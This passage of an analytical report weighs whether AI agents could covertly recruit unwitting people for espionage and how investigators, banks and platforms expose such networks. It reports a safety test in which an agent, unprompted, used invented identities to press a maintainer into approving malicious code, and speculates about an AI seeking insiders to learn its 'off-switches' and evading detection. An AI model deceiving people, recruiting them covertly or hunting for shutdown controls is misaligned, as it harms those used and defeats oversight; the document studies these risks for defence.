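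"Shown" means only that an AI system is able to do something. In most of the tests behind that label, people had told the system what to do, and it may never do the same thing unprompted.

No entry in the last two columns is marked "shown", because experiments usually stop once a participant has clicked, signed or installed something, and the researchers record the result themselves. These experiments don't test whether an AI could have checked the work or whether the participant would have kept quiet about it.

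Krook points out that an agent can hire through ordinary gig platforms only if a user gives it card details or a login. Without those, it would probably have to pay in cryptocurrency. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 RentAHuman postings, and only 13 of them offered this.

### The small paid errand

In 2023, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to them. Software posted about a third of the tasks in the RentAHuman sample. Few errands need much of a cover story. For example, someone in Porto walked in circles outside the city hall for €9 without learning why. Many useful errands also look harmless because they are harmless on their own.

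Getting finished work is harder. Plenty of workers applied to postings on RentAHuman, but nearly all the places stayed empty, whether people or software had posted them. Postings made through the website had filled 1.1% of their places, compared with 0.4% for those made through the programming interface and 0.3% for those made through MCP. A few postings with hundreds of places each dominate these rates, so the gap between people and software may not reflect a real difference.

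An agent would also have trouble checking the work it did receive. Krook notes that an agent can hire people to use senses it lacks, for example by smelling whether food has gone off. The agent then has to take the worker's word for it. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns case officers about a similar problem. Sources have always invented information, but a convincing fake photograph or document used to require an intelligence service's help. Now anyone with a generative model can make one, including a worker who hasn't done the task.

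Recruits on larger errands also need a cover story. Smashing Security's *The Russian accused of spying on Palantir from Starbucks* (2026) describes a man allegedly recruited on Telegram for $15,000 to spy on the American data company Palantir. When caught, he said he had wanted to ask a woman out.

The best test of this conclusion would have AI agents run whole errands without help, from posting the advertisement to checking the result. If the work they got back was usually unusable, these errands would have little value even though they are easy to order.

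### The commissioned report

Dickson Yeo's advertisement for a fake consultancy brought him more than 400 résumés. An AI agent has since recruited staff in much the same way, though openly, for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. A recruiter may not even need a company to commission work, since several analysts sent work to North Korean hackers after a few emails.

A request for analysis looks ordinary, and the result is text, which a language model can read and compare with published sources. But an analyst in a hurry could have a language model write the report, and the AI system would then have paid for something it could have produced itself.

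An autonomous AI could plausibly use this kind of cover, but the documented cases don't establish that it could do so alone, because people chose the targets even where ChatGPT wrote the messages. Such covers also fail easily. One message to the real Jenny Town exposed the North Koreans who were impersonating her.

Posing as a paying client yields only what an informed person would tell such a client. Even Yeo planned to drop his cover when seeking classified material. An AI could probably obtain opinions and background this way, but not secrets. The verdict on this method would move from "plausible" to "shown" if investigators seized a sponsor's computer and found that no person had been choosing the targets. It would weaken if tests found that most specialists ask to speak to somebody first and withdraw when nobody can take the call.

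### A friendship by text

In the week-long WhatsApp experiment, participants trusted the AI more than their human partner, and more of them installed an app when the AI asked than when the human did. These results support both uses of "shown" in this row, but the rest of the row is more speculative. The researchers found the participants and told them to keep chatting, whereas Cass, the agent that tried to sell mugs, approached strangers and sold nothing. Affection can replace payment, as it did for several women who spied for East Germany. It may also keep people quiet, although the interpreter in Paris wanted to confess.

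People eventually expect to meet a friend or lover. The couriers who drove a parcel across the Baltic states did so for people they had known for years, and nobody has tested whether months of messages from a stranger would persuade someone to do the same. Researchers could message volunteers for some weeks and then ask them for a harmless favour that takes an afternoon, such as collecting a box from the other side of town. If most refused, recruiting through online friendship or romance would work only for tasks people can do on their phones.

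### Professionals and front organisations

Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, hired tradespeople by email and paid their invoices. Hiring an investigator or a surveyor involves much the same steps. A licensed professional's report is also better evidence than a stranger's photograph, because the professional could lose their licence for a false report.

An AI would have difficulty posing as a client, because professionals often need a name for the contract and some have a legal duty to check it. The people accused of plotting against Masih Alinejad deceived American private investigators about who their client was, but they had a state's money.

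An AI agent inside a real firm would not have this problem. The client and the invoice would be real, though the firm's managers would not know about the job. One documented job like this would be enough to change "dependent" to "shown". Such a job would also leave records, like the emails and messages that helped convict Michael McMahon.

AI has made the visible part of a front organisation very easy to produce. A marketing firm working for the Israeli government created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, according to Orr Bueno's *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (2026).

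Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, describes a more elaborate example, an institute that presented itself as an Israeli think tank and ranked nearly 200 countries by their "true sovereignty". OpenAI concluded that it belonged to an influence operation that very probably came from Russia. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and removed signs that a non-native speaker had written the texts. The institute's website listed hundreds of experts, and some of them, including a vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, knew nothing about it.

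Those experts had done nothing, so they were not unwitting intermediaries. The journalists and academics who cited the ranking came closer, since they passed on the institute's work without knowing whose it was. Even so, the operation's reach was modest, according to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

A front organization aimed only at readers may need little more than a website. Mortimer (2026), in *Mysterious Right-Wing Think Tank Demanding Charity 'Transparency'*, found that a group with no legal status and invented author names had won wide press coverage. But a website cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or pay salaries. The CIA's foundations had accountants and filed tax returns. The student leaders who knew of the CIA's role also faced prison if they revealed it, whereas an AI has no such hold over anyone.

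Krook imagines an AI agent that hires an innocent person to register a company. If investigators found a real company set up this way, with staff and a bank account, a front organisation would look much easier for an AI to copy than the table suggests.

### Insiders and rehearsals

Part of a false-flag recruitment can happen at a distance. Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa says he was on his way to join the Ukrainian forces when Romanian police detained him for preparing sabotage that served Russia. In the petition experiments, most of the people the AI persuaded already supported the cause. An AI might well get an insider to talk by claiming to represent a cause the insider believed in.

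Keeping an insider is much harder. Someone who risks prison will want to know who can protect them, and may ask for a meeting. When the interpreter in Paris lost her nerve, the East Germans sent someone posing as a priest to see her, but an AI has nobody to send. It would also struggle to judge the documents it received, because it may have only one source and couldn't check them against another's, as an intelligence service can.

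An AI with goals of its own might want an insider more than any other kind of recruit. Mulligan lists information about "off-switches" among the things that only human sources could obtain. People would hide these switches from AI systems, since the switches are meant to stop a system that has escaped control, so an AI that wanted to find them would need help from someone who already knew about them.

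On present evidence, an AI could make the first approach to an insider but probably could not manage that person as a source over time. A court case would overturn that judgement if it showed that someone with access to secrets had passed on material for months to a handler that turned out to be software.

A job rehearsed in person is the hardest of the seven methods to copy. Siti Aisyah's handlers dealt with her face to face, and the last prank differed from the earlier ones mainly in the liquid on her hands. An AI could order harmless stunts remotely, but it would need an accomplice who knew the liquid's purpose to bring it. This assessment would change if an AI had already recruited such an accomplice, or if a robot could pass for one.

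### Does espionage still need a person?

*The Digital Case Officer*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, makes the boldest case for automating recruitment. It draws on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. SCSP argues that AI can assist every stage by picking out people with access and a grievance, profiling them, chatting with them under invented identities, wording the pitch, and advising the source afterwards.

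SCSP's summary says an AI could hold "hundreds" of conversations at once, but the figure elsewhere is "dozens". Neither figure comes from a test. SCSP is describing what might be possible "if technology were the only limit", and some of its claims overstate what AI can do. For example, it claims that an AI never forgets a detail, but the agent in the WhatsApp experiment forgot a participant's name.

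The claim about choosing targets has more support. Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) reports that several European intelligence services are testing an AI tool to find possible recruits inside Russia's services, which is only an early step toward recruiting them. The tool uses a dataset from Moscow's Bauman university, which trains Russian military intelligence officers.

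Even in SCSP's own illustration, a story written by a language model and set in 2028, the AI notices a frustrated researcher and starts a conversation on a message board, but a human case officer takes over after about a week and arranges a meeting. Workers in the scam compounds described a similar handover once a victim trusted the persona.

SCSP gives two reasons for keeping people involved in recruitment. The first is that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country, but SCSP weakens this claim by also describing an AI that chats for months "until trust is established". The second is a rule that an accountable officer should approve every recruitment and every dangerous task. An intelligence service can adopt that rule, but it would not restrain an AI that recruited people without anyone's permission.

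Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation and a former CIA case officer, concedes that the best models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". He nevertheless expects human sources to become more valuable, for three reasons:

- AI will make good technical intelligence cheap for everyone, so it will no longer give any state much of an advantage. What only a human source knows may then decide the matter.
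- AI will fill the world with false information. If an adversary hides every real telephone call among ten convincing fakes, someone on the inside may be able to tell which is real.
- People will trust electronic messages less, which makes meetings and hidden packages useful again.

The first two reasons explain why a sponsor would want human sources, and they might also apply to an AI sponsor. Only the third counts against an AI as a recruiter. Mulligan reasons that listeners cannot separate the evidence in a message from pure persuasion, so as persuasion improves, a rational listener should discount whatever they do not hear in person. An AI that can never meet anyone could not avoid that discount. But people may not discount messages this way. In the debating experiments, participants found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones.

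Mulligan also gives an example of the small paid errand in a footnote. An AI surveillance system may be unable to tell litter from a paper cup in which a spy has hidden something. Mulligan suggests the system could advertise for somebody nearby to inspect the rubbish for a small fee. That person would not need to know they were helping to catch a spy.

Cunliffe's University of Salford study, *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (2023), is the most sceptical about online contact. It examines whether such contact can help Western services recruit senior officials living in Russia or China, and finds what Cunliffe calls a tradecraft paradox. The more dangerous a contact is, the more an officer needs to trust the target before risking it, but in a closely watched state the officer has no safe way to develop that trust.

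Communicating by message is risky too, because the state may read or store the messages. According to Chinese state media, a foreign operative called "Feige" ran a low-ranking source for several years through QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Once the authorities had narrowed their investigation, they used Feige's old messages to find around forty more suspected spies. The hundreds of conversations SCSP describes would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

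The person who answers a recruiter may also be an impostor. Cunliffe describes a Russian operative who pressured an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials replied in the diplomat's name and arranged a meeting of their own. An agent as easy to fool as Cass would be bad at spotting such a fake reply.

The paradox is weaker for an AI, but only on the recruiter's side. An intelligence service hesitates partly because it could lose an officer, whereas an AI loses almost nothing if a message fails, so it needs less trust before it tries. The target's risk stays the same, so an official in Moscow who hears from a friendly stranger still has good reason to suspect a trap.

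Cunliffe expects online recruitment to work better on "safer soil" outside Moscow and Beijing. He cites the German security service, which accused China of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through networks such as LinkedIn. The paradox therefore applies to insiders in closely watched states, whether the recruiter approaches them through friendship or under a false flag. It hardly affects Yeo's American applicants or a worker on RentAHuman.

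These writers disagree mainly about how much trust a recruiter can build without meeting anyone. That question matters for recruiting insiders, for long friendships and, to a lesser extent, for commissioned reports. None of them says much about hired professionals or rehearsed jobs, and only Mulligan mentions small errands, in a footnote. Small errands require less trust, because someone paid $10 to phone a library does not have to rely on the sponsor to keep them out of prison.

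### What only a state can offer

An AI can write to thousands of people for a few cents each, in most languages and at any hour. These advantages matter most when a sponsor can use almost anyone. Russian recruiters already post millions of errands without AI, so AI would mainly add the ability to converse with people who reply. Scale helps little when a sponsor needs a specific person, such as one particular harbour pilot. In the German phishing study, emails written by a researcher got more than twice the click rate of emails written by the software.

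Patience is a less certain advantage for an AI. The East Germans may have watched one interpreter for two years before approaching her. Boredom wouldn't stop a model from waiting that long, but its owner could cancel the payment card, switch off the agent or replace the model long before the two years were up.

A state can give its officers diplomatic cover, so those who are exposed are usually expelled rather than arrested. Nobody can arrest an AI either, but it has no embassy, genuine passports, secret budget or safe house where it can calm a frightened source. It may also inspire less loyalty. SCSP warns that a source who discovered they had risked their life for a machine could feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

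Someone recruited for a small errand needs none of these things, though an insider may need all of them. An AI agent inside a company has more to offer recruits than a lone AI but less than a state, because it can use the company's name, address and money. It could not protect anyone from prison, but most contractors do not ask for such protection.

### Has an AI done this unprompted?

Nobody appears to have confirmed a case in which an AI agent, on its own initiative, recruited an unwitting person for a covert purpose. One could have happened without anyone noticing, because the recruit would not know whom they were serving and the agent's owner might never read its messages.

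The closest case is the July 2026 test in which an agent running on Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI reports that the agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but nobody had forbidden it either, because AISI had not previously thought that a model with alignment training clearly needed such an instruction.

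The AI there tried to use an unwitting person, and it chose both the person and the lie. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) contrasts this with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face the same month, in which OpenAI's models attacked computer systems rather than people during internal testing.

The AISI case is only a partial example. The agent offered no payment and sought no action in the physical world, and AISI cannot yet say how far it believed the people were real. AISI ran Mythos 5 on the challenge 43 times, but most of the unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the test gives no useful estimate of how often this would happen. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

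Other candidates are weaker. On RentAHuman, an account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying, "I need a body." The posting drew 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think it is consistent with an AI having written it, but it could also be a person's joke, and the account was open about what the work was for.

Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence in 2021 with a crossbow. Chail had told a chatbot about his existing plan to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged it. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he went ahead.

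A confirmed case would need a record showing that nobody had asked the agent to recruit, proof that it had hidden its purpose or sponsor, and a person who had done the job. AISI has the first two but lacks the third because the maintainer said no.

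## How did counterintelligence services uncover such networks?

The AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code failed because the people it approached were alert. Counterintelligence services have rarely been able to rely on such alertness. They have found spies and their helpers by reading messages, comparing records, posing as buyers and listening to people who came forward, which has often taken years.

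### What the counts show

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) draws on open sources to analyse a Defense Department database of 209 Americans who spied or tried to. It groups them by the year they began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
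| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Surveillance, as a share of known detection methods | 32% | 28% | 36% |
| Tips, as a share of known detection methods | 33% | 30% | 22% |

Most of these spies volunteered. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 offered their services and 87 were recruited, 57 of them by foreign intelligence services and 30 by friends or relatives.

Part of the fall in long careers, which Herbig calls heartening, comes from how the study groups people. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and anyone still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from the data. The latest group therefore probably overstates the share of short careers.

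The detection figures call for even more caution. They count methods, so a person investigated in several ways may appear more than once. Herbig warns that the authorities keep such details vague and may even doctor them. Surveillance is the most common method in the latest group, but investigators seldom watch somebody without a reason, and the figures do not show what first made them suspicious.

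The database also leaves out most unwitting people, such as a courier who thought he was carrying massage pillows, because it covers only people with a conviction for, or clear evidence of, spying or attempted spying.

Later counts cover different groups. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That total includes people who targeted private organisations, so it does not show a sevenfold increase in spying.

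*Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) repeated the American approach for European convictions between 2010 and 2021, and noted how little was known about how European spies were caught. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has since studied 70 people convicted in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Russia was behind two-thirds of the cases. A third of the spies had worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague, according to Nordic Defence Sector. In BB.LV's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026), a co-author of the study says people used for single tasks sometimes do not know who receives their information.

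These figures exclude undetected cases. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a professor at an Estonian university, had spied for Moscow for 14 years. Earlier counts would have missed him. In Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, Norwegian intelligence scholar Tom Røseth says that encrypted apps make spying very difficult to prove and that the convictions are "only the tip of the iceberg". Unwitting helpers are even harder to count because they cannot confess to something they did not know they were doing.

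### One courier, two atomic spies

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent their reports to Moscow as enciphered telegrams. *Venona*, a documentary history from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA (Benson and Warner, 1996), explains how American codebreakers came to read some of them. A Soviet clerk first replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a printed page that only the sender and recipient were supposed to have. In early 1942, for unknown reasons, the Soviet printers duplicated more than 35,000 of these pages and bound the copies into different pads.

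Reusing a page of random numbers ruins the protection because subtracting one message from the other cancels those numbers. Suppose the random number 8350 is added to two invented code numbers, 4127 and 9016. Adding each digit separately and dropping any tens gives 2477 and 7366. Subtracting the second result from the first digit by digit, and adding ten whenever a digit would be negative, gives 5111. Subtracting 9016 from 4127 in the same way also gives 5111. The difference no longer depends on the random number, so codebreakers can start on the underlying code.

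According to NSA's *A Highly Controversial Case of Espionage* (2018), the codebreakers solved the messages at least five years after the events described in them. The FBI could use the decrypted messages to start an investigation but never as evidence in court.

Even readable messages usually identified people only by covername. In September 1949 the FBI worked out that REST and CHARLES both meant the physicist Klaus Fuchs, because one message quoted a paper he had written. Fuchs had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. British officers questioned him, and the FBI then looked for the American courier he had known as "Raymond". On 22 May 1950 Fuchs picked out a photograph of Harry Gold, a chemist, according to the Nuclear Museum. The FBI arrested Gold in Philadelphia that day. The NSA attributes Gold's identification more to his wartime journeys, which investigators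 could trace because the government had controlled travel closely.

Gold had no access to secrets himself. He was a cutout, and the Soviets used Americans like him because they wrongly believed the FBI was following Soviet officers everywhere. But they had also sent Gold to collect information from David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Greenglass confessed 24 days after Gold's arrest and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

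The FBI might have found Greenglass without Gold, because the agent Robert Lamphere had suspected since February that another covername belonged to a soldier at Los Alamos. But Gold's statements made the search much shorter. If the Soviets had used a separate courier for Greenglass, they would have had to trust one more person, but Gold could not have led anyone to him.

Gold knew what he was doing, which made him a careful courier. Distillations reports that after missing a handover, he kept a packet of blueprints with him for two weeks, even while buying groceries. Vasily Kovacs, by contrast, reportedly left his parcel of supposed massage pillows in an unlocked car. After his arrest, Gold was also far more useful to the FBI, because he could explain what he had carried and for whom, and he testified against other members of the ring.

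Herbig describes a similar go-between in a more recent Chinese case. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana, collected information for a contact in China from James Fondren, a retired air force officer, and Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Fondren wrote opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each, and kept writing them after he returned to government work. Kuo told him that the papers went to officials in Taiwan, but Fondren probably did not believe this, because he had played golf with the Chinese contact. Prosecutors charged Kuo and Bergersen in 2008 and Fondren in 2009.

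### Matching one record with another

The Venona investigators also identified people from office paperwork. According to a decrypted message from January 1945, a source called SIMA was moving to the Justice Department's headquarters in Washington. The date matched the transfer of Judith Coplon, a young analyst, from New York. The FBI then sent documents through her office as bait, and in March 1949 it arrested her and a Soviet official while she was carrying papers in her purse. Appeal courts later overturned both of her convictions. Investigators had learned from the records whom to watch, but they still had to prove a crime without mentioning the decrypted messages.

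Passports and flight bookings allow the same kind of matching. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partner The Insider examined two Russians whom Britain had charged with the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury. The men travelled as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, and their passport numbers were only three apart. The investigators identified both as GRU officers. Travel records then helped connect them with a third officer, who used the name Sergey Fedotov. He had been in Britain at the time of the poisoning and in Bulgaria when an arms dealer fell gravely ill there in 2015.

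Someone in Moscow had apparently issued the false identities in batches, so one exposed name led to others, even though each identity might have survived a border check on its own. The printers who duplicated the cipher pages had taken a similar shortcut. However, much of the data in the GRU investigations came from leaked Russian databases, and a sponsor that guards its records better would be harder to trace.

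Sometimes investigators hold one piece of evidence for years before another explains it. Herbig gives the example of Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman who around 2000 emailed a London website that promoted violent jihad. Police later searched the home of the website's founder, Babar Ahmad, and found a disk with the planned route of an American battle group that included Abujihaad's ship, along with notes on the group's weaknesses.

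In December 2006 the FBI arrested Abujihaad's former roommate, who was planning a separate attack in Illinois. The roommate said that two years earlier, when Abujihaad learned of Ahmad's arrest, he had burst into tears, said "I think this is about me!" and destroyed his videos and emails. This gave investigators a strong reason to connect Abujihaad's emails, which on their own showed only that he was a sailor with extreme opinions, to the disk, which showed that somebody had leaked the route. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in March 2007, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

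### Officers posing as the buyer

An investigator who already suspects someone can offer that person a chance to spy. In the mid-1980s, Randy Jeffries took classified pages home from work and twice visited the Soviet Military Office in Washington. FBI agents had noticed him there, so they telephoned him, pretending to be Soviets, and invited him to a hotel. Jeffries told them he had already handed over more than 40 pages without being paid, and asked for $5,000.

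The method hardly changed over the next 25 years. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an air force laboratory, lost his access to secret material in 2011 and took technical data about the network that controls military satellites with him when he retired. He sold it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he believed represented China. Such meetings also give prosecutors a recording. At least ten people in Herbig's latest group met their supposed buyers in hotel or motel rooms, where the FBI had become good at collecting evidence.

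In 2009 an FBI employee telephoned Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high security clearances, and claimed to be from the Mossad. Nozette agreed to supply secrets and later pleaded guilty to attempted espionage. Prosecutors did not accuse Israel of any wrongdoing.

In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, mailed a foreign government a package with an offer to sell secrets about submarine reactors. That government gave the package to the FBI, and an undercover agent then corresponded with Toebbe, posing as the buyer. To convince him, the FBI arranged a signal at a building in Washington associated with the country and paid him in cryptocurrency. He left memory cards, one of them inside a peanut butter sandwich, at agreed hiding places.

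The evidence against Toebbe is stronger because he had offered to sell secrets before any officer contacted him. In Nozette's case, the FBI made the offer, so it is less clear whether he would ever have found a real buyer. Neither operation had a foreign spy network to expose, because each man was dealing only with an FBI agent.

A sting of this kind tests whether somebody is willing to spy, so it is a poor way to find unwitting intermediaries. If an officer posing as a foreign spy had offered Marta, the retired harbour pilot, money for naval secrets, she might well have refused and called the police. Her refusal would have suggested she was innocent, but she might still have sent Northquay Research another report on warships the following week.

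### People who come forward

Some of the most valuable information has come from people inside the networks. In autumn 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had helped to run Soviet sources, gave the FBI details of spies in the State Department, the Treasury and the White House. Moscow had been taking direct control of sources that Bentley and other American Communists had handled. Benson and Warner write that these helpers resented the change and had learned far more about other agents than they needed to know.

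Bentley's story led to no espionage prosecutions. The FBI could not use wiretap evidence in court against the people she had named, and it failed to catch them in the act. Still, she could describe a whole network. A disposable agent can usually describe one task and the name on a messaging account, so investigators need many more reports to learn as much.

The Security Service of Ukraine runs a Telegram chatbot to collect reports of attempted recruitment. The chatbot is called "Burn the FSB-man", after Russia's Federal Security Service. It asks which app the recruiter used, what target they proposed, and which telephone number or nickname they gave, according to the agency's *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment*. If two strangers name the same account, an analyst can connect their reports.

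*Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) states that people had sent in more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, and that the authorities had detained more than 600 people involved in sabotage over 18 months. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping, but the two totals do not show how many arrests began with a report or how many people received an offer and told nobody.

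The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* says that the agency recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, and that it and the police solved 249 and prevented 84. It also does not separate the cases that began with a tip from the public from those that began with surveillance or a seized phone.

Officers visited schools and universities across Ukraine and handed out their personal telephone numbers. A few days after a talk in the Ternopil region, a student told a police officer that somebody had tried to recruit her. A Ukrainian security official told LB.ua (2026) that her report prevented a crime and helped identify the handler. The official was defending his own agency's programme, but his account is specific enough to be useful.

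The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns of escalating ‘false flag’ recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians* describes how Russian recruiters sometimes pose as Ukrainian police or security officers and threaten to prosecute people for invented offences unless they help with arson or sabotage. Frightened victims may not know whom to trust, and may believe that the authorities already know what is happening. The agency therefore tells people that it does not assign "tasks" or send official documents through messaging apps.

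Recruits who have already done something illegal have another reason to keep quiet. Røseth says that some Ukrainians first carry out actions they believe have nothing to do with Russian intelligence, and that handlers then use those actions against them. The best time to report is therefore before the first job, when the recruit has little to fear, although the recruit also knows little at that point.

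Other countries have published less about their results. Germany has run a media campaign warning people not to become "disposable agents", according to Hvylya. Euronews reported 20 espionage cases linked to Iran and 30 indictments in Israel over about a year, but these prosecution counts do not show whether public warnings worked. Britain has warned about approaches on LinkedIn. None of the three countries appears to have published how many useful reports its warnings produced.

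### Fifteen helpers and one telephone call

Suppose a sponsor uses 15 intermediaries, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting the job. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%, so the chance of at least one report is about 37%. In general, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that one person reports and n is the number of people. If a public campaign raised p to 10%, the chance would rise to about 79%.

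These probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured what share of unwitting helpers report. But the calculation shows why a sponsor cannot make many small errands safe just by keeping each one dull, since a risk that is acceptable with one helper becomes hard to ignore with 15.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, since all 15 recruits may have heard the same cover story. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the story is convincing, and each recruit then has a 1% chance of reporting. If the story is clumsy, each has an 11% chance. The average is still 3%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 37% to 28%. Recruits who know one another may also agree to keep quiet. If all 15 always made the same choice, the chance of any report would be only 3%.

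A single report may achieve very little. If the police hear that a stranger paid someone €20 to photograph a gate, there is no obvious crime. Two reports that mention the same gate or the same account are much more interesting. With 15 independent helpers, the chance of at least two reports is about 7% if each helper has a 3% chance of reporting, and 45% if each has a 10% chance. Roughly tripling the reporting rate makes a pair of reports more than six times as likely, so a good campaign matters more than the first calculation suggests.

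Somebody also has to compare the two reports. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter naming 11 Soviet intelligence officers in North America and two of their sources. Its agents quickly decided the letter was genuine and largely accurate, although they doubted its claim that Soviet officers were passing secrets to Japan. They watched the people it named, but the FBI apparently did not give copies of the letter to other agencies until after the war.

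Something similar happened with Bentley. In 1947 a grand jury was questioning people she had accused while army codebreakers were reading Soviet messages that would support her story. The investigators and codebreakers did not yet know about each other's work, though each had evidence the other badly needed.

### What if the recruiter were software?

Surveillance would be much less useful against an AI recruiter, which has no embassy to watch and cannot come to a meeting. In Herbig's latest group, meetings in person made up 44 of the 77 recorded ways of attempting to pass information, and about a quarter of the people whose first step is known began by contacting a foreign embassy. Police could still watch the recruit or the place where the job is due to happen, but they would have to learn about one of them first.

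Passport and travel investigations would also find nothing on an AI recruiter's side, because they depend on officers who travel. Investigators could not wait for a defector either, because an AI acting alone has no disgruntled colleague who might sell its file. By contrast, a Russian source helped the FBI catch Robert Hanssen, who had spied from inside the bureau for more than two decades, according to *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026). Source reporting also contributed to the case against Aldrich Ames at the CIA, along with an investigation of his finances.

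Graves points out that investigators can pause an AI system, copy it and question it in ways they could not with a human officer. They can also examine some of its internal activity and compare that with its answers. But they first need to find the system and get access to it, and an owner who does not know that the system has hired anyone has no reason to look.

Codebreaking depends on a sponsor who sends reports home. An AI acting alone would have no headquarters to report to, but its messages and instructions might remain in the logs of the company that runs it, where they would be much easier to read than coded Soviet telegrams. For AI systems inside intelligence agencies, Graves recommends tracking what each one can access and rechecking it periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff. An ordinary firm that did the same might find a harbour observer whom no manager had requested.

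Reusing couriers or accounts would also be a weakness for an AI recruiter. In the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had created. An investigator who found one of those accounts could have used it to connect the runs, much as the FBI got from Fuchs to Greenglass through Gold, the courier they shared.

Officers could pose as the sponsor, as they do now, but with less preparation, because a recruit who knows the handler only through text would have no face, voice or accent to compare. Investigators could also pose as recruits, as Vot Tak's journalists did, and might talk an AI agent into revealing its secrets, as Hannah Fry did with Cass.

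People can report a suspicious approach without knowing who is behind it. The student in Ternopil did not need to know who was writing to her before she asked for help. But current campaigns mostly warn about foreign spies, easy money and arson, and few people would think to call a security service about being paid €9 to walk in circles. An AI could also easily use a new nickname for every recruit, so analysts might fail to match two reports about the same sponsor. Opening a new payment account each time would be harder, and banks and job platforms are more likely than the police to notice when several recruits are paid from the same account.

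## What has worked for banks, employers and job platforms?

Banks, delivery companies and employers can notice things that police cannot, because they keep business records of payments, parcels and computers. Several frauds that rely on ordinary people leave traces in those records. Money mules pass on stolen funds, parcel mules forward goods bought with stolen cards, and people in the United States host laptops for North Koreans who pretend to work from there.

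### Money mules

A money mule usually keeps a commission from each transfer and sends the rest on. On 14 October 2026 Latvian police detained a courier, born in 1959, who they say did much the same with cash. According to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026), he said a foreign company had offered him work and that he had never met his employer.

A bank checks its customers at two points. When someone opens an account, the bank has to verify their identity, usually by comparing an official document with the person or a live picture of them. A genuine mule, such as the student who moves Northquay's money, passes easily because the passport is his own.

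After that, the bank monitors transactions. Its software compares an account's activity with what the bank knows about the owner and with how other accounts are used. Suppose the student usually receives €900 a month from his parents. One week, four strangers send him €2,400 each, and he forwards 95% of each sum within an hour. Any one of these transfers could be innocent, but together they look like activity in a mule's account. The bank can delay the next payment, ask him about it and report its suspicion to the authorities. The evidence becomes much stronger if one of the four strangers reports a fraud to their own bank, which can then identify the account that received the money.

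Such a complaint is useful only if it reaches the student's bank or the police, who may be in another country. Banks and police forces exchange this information through the European Money Mule Action (EMMA), a series of operations supported by the EU's police agency, Europol. The figures below come from European Banking Federation (2021), the federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022), and, for 2023, its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* and AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023).

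| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules identified | 18,351 | 8,755 | 10,759 |
| Recruiters identified | 324 | 222 | 474 |
| Arrests | 1,803 | 2,469 | 1,013 |
| Losses or laundering prevented | €67.5 million | €17.5 million | €32 million |

About 2,800 banks and other financial institutions took part in 2023. The operations ran for different periods and in different countries, so the changes from year to year are not a trend. The totals do not show how many mules the banks missed, or how many of those identified thought they had a real job. Police found far more mules than recruiters, about 23 for each recruiter even in 2023. Banks can see the mule's account, but the mule may know the recruiter only as a name on a phone.

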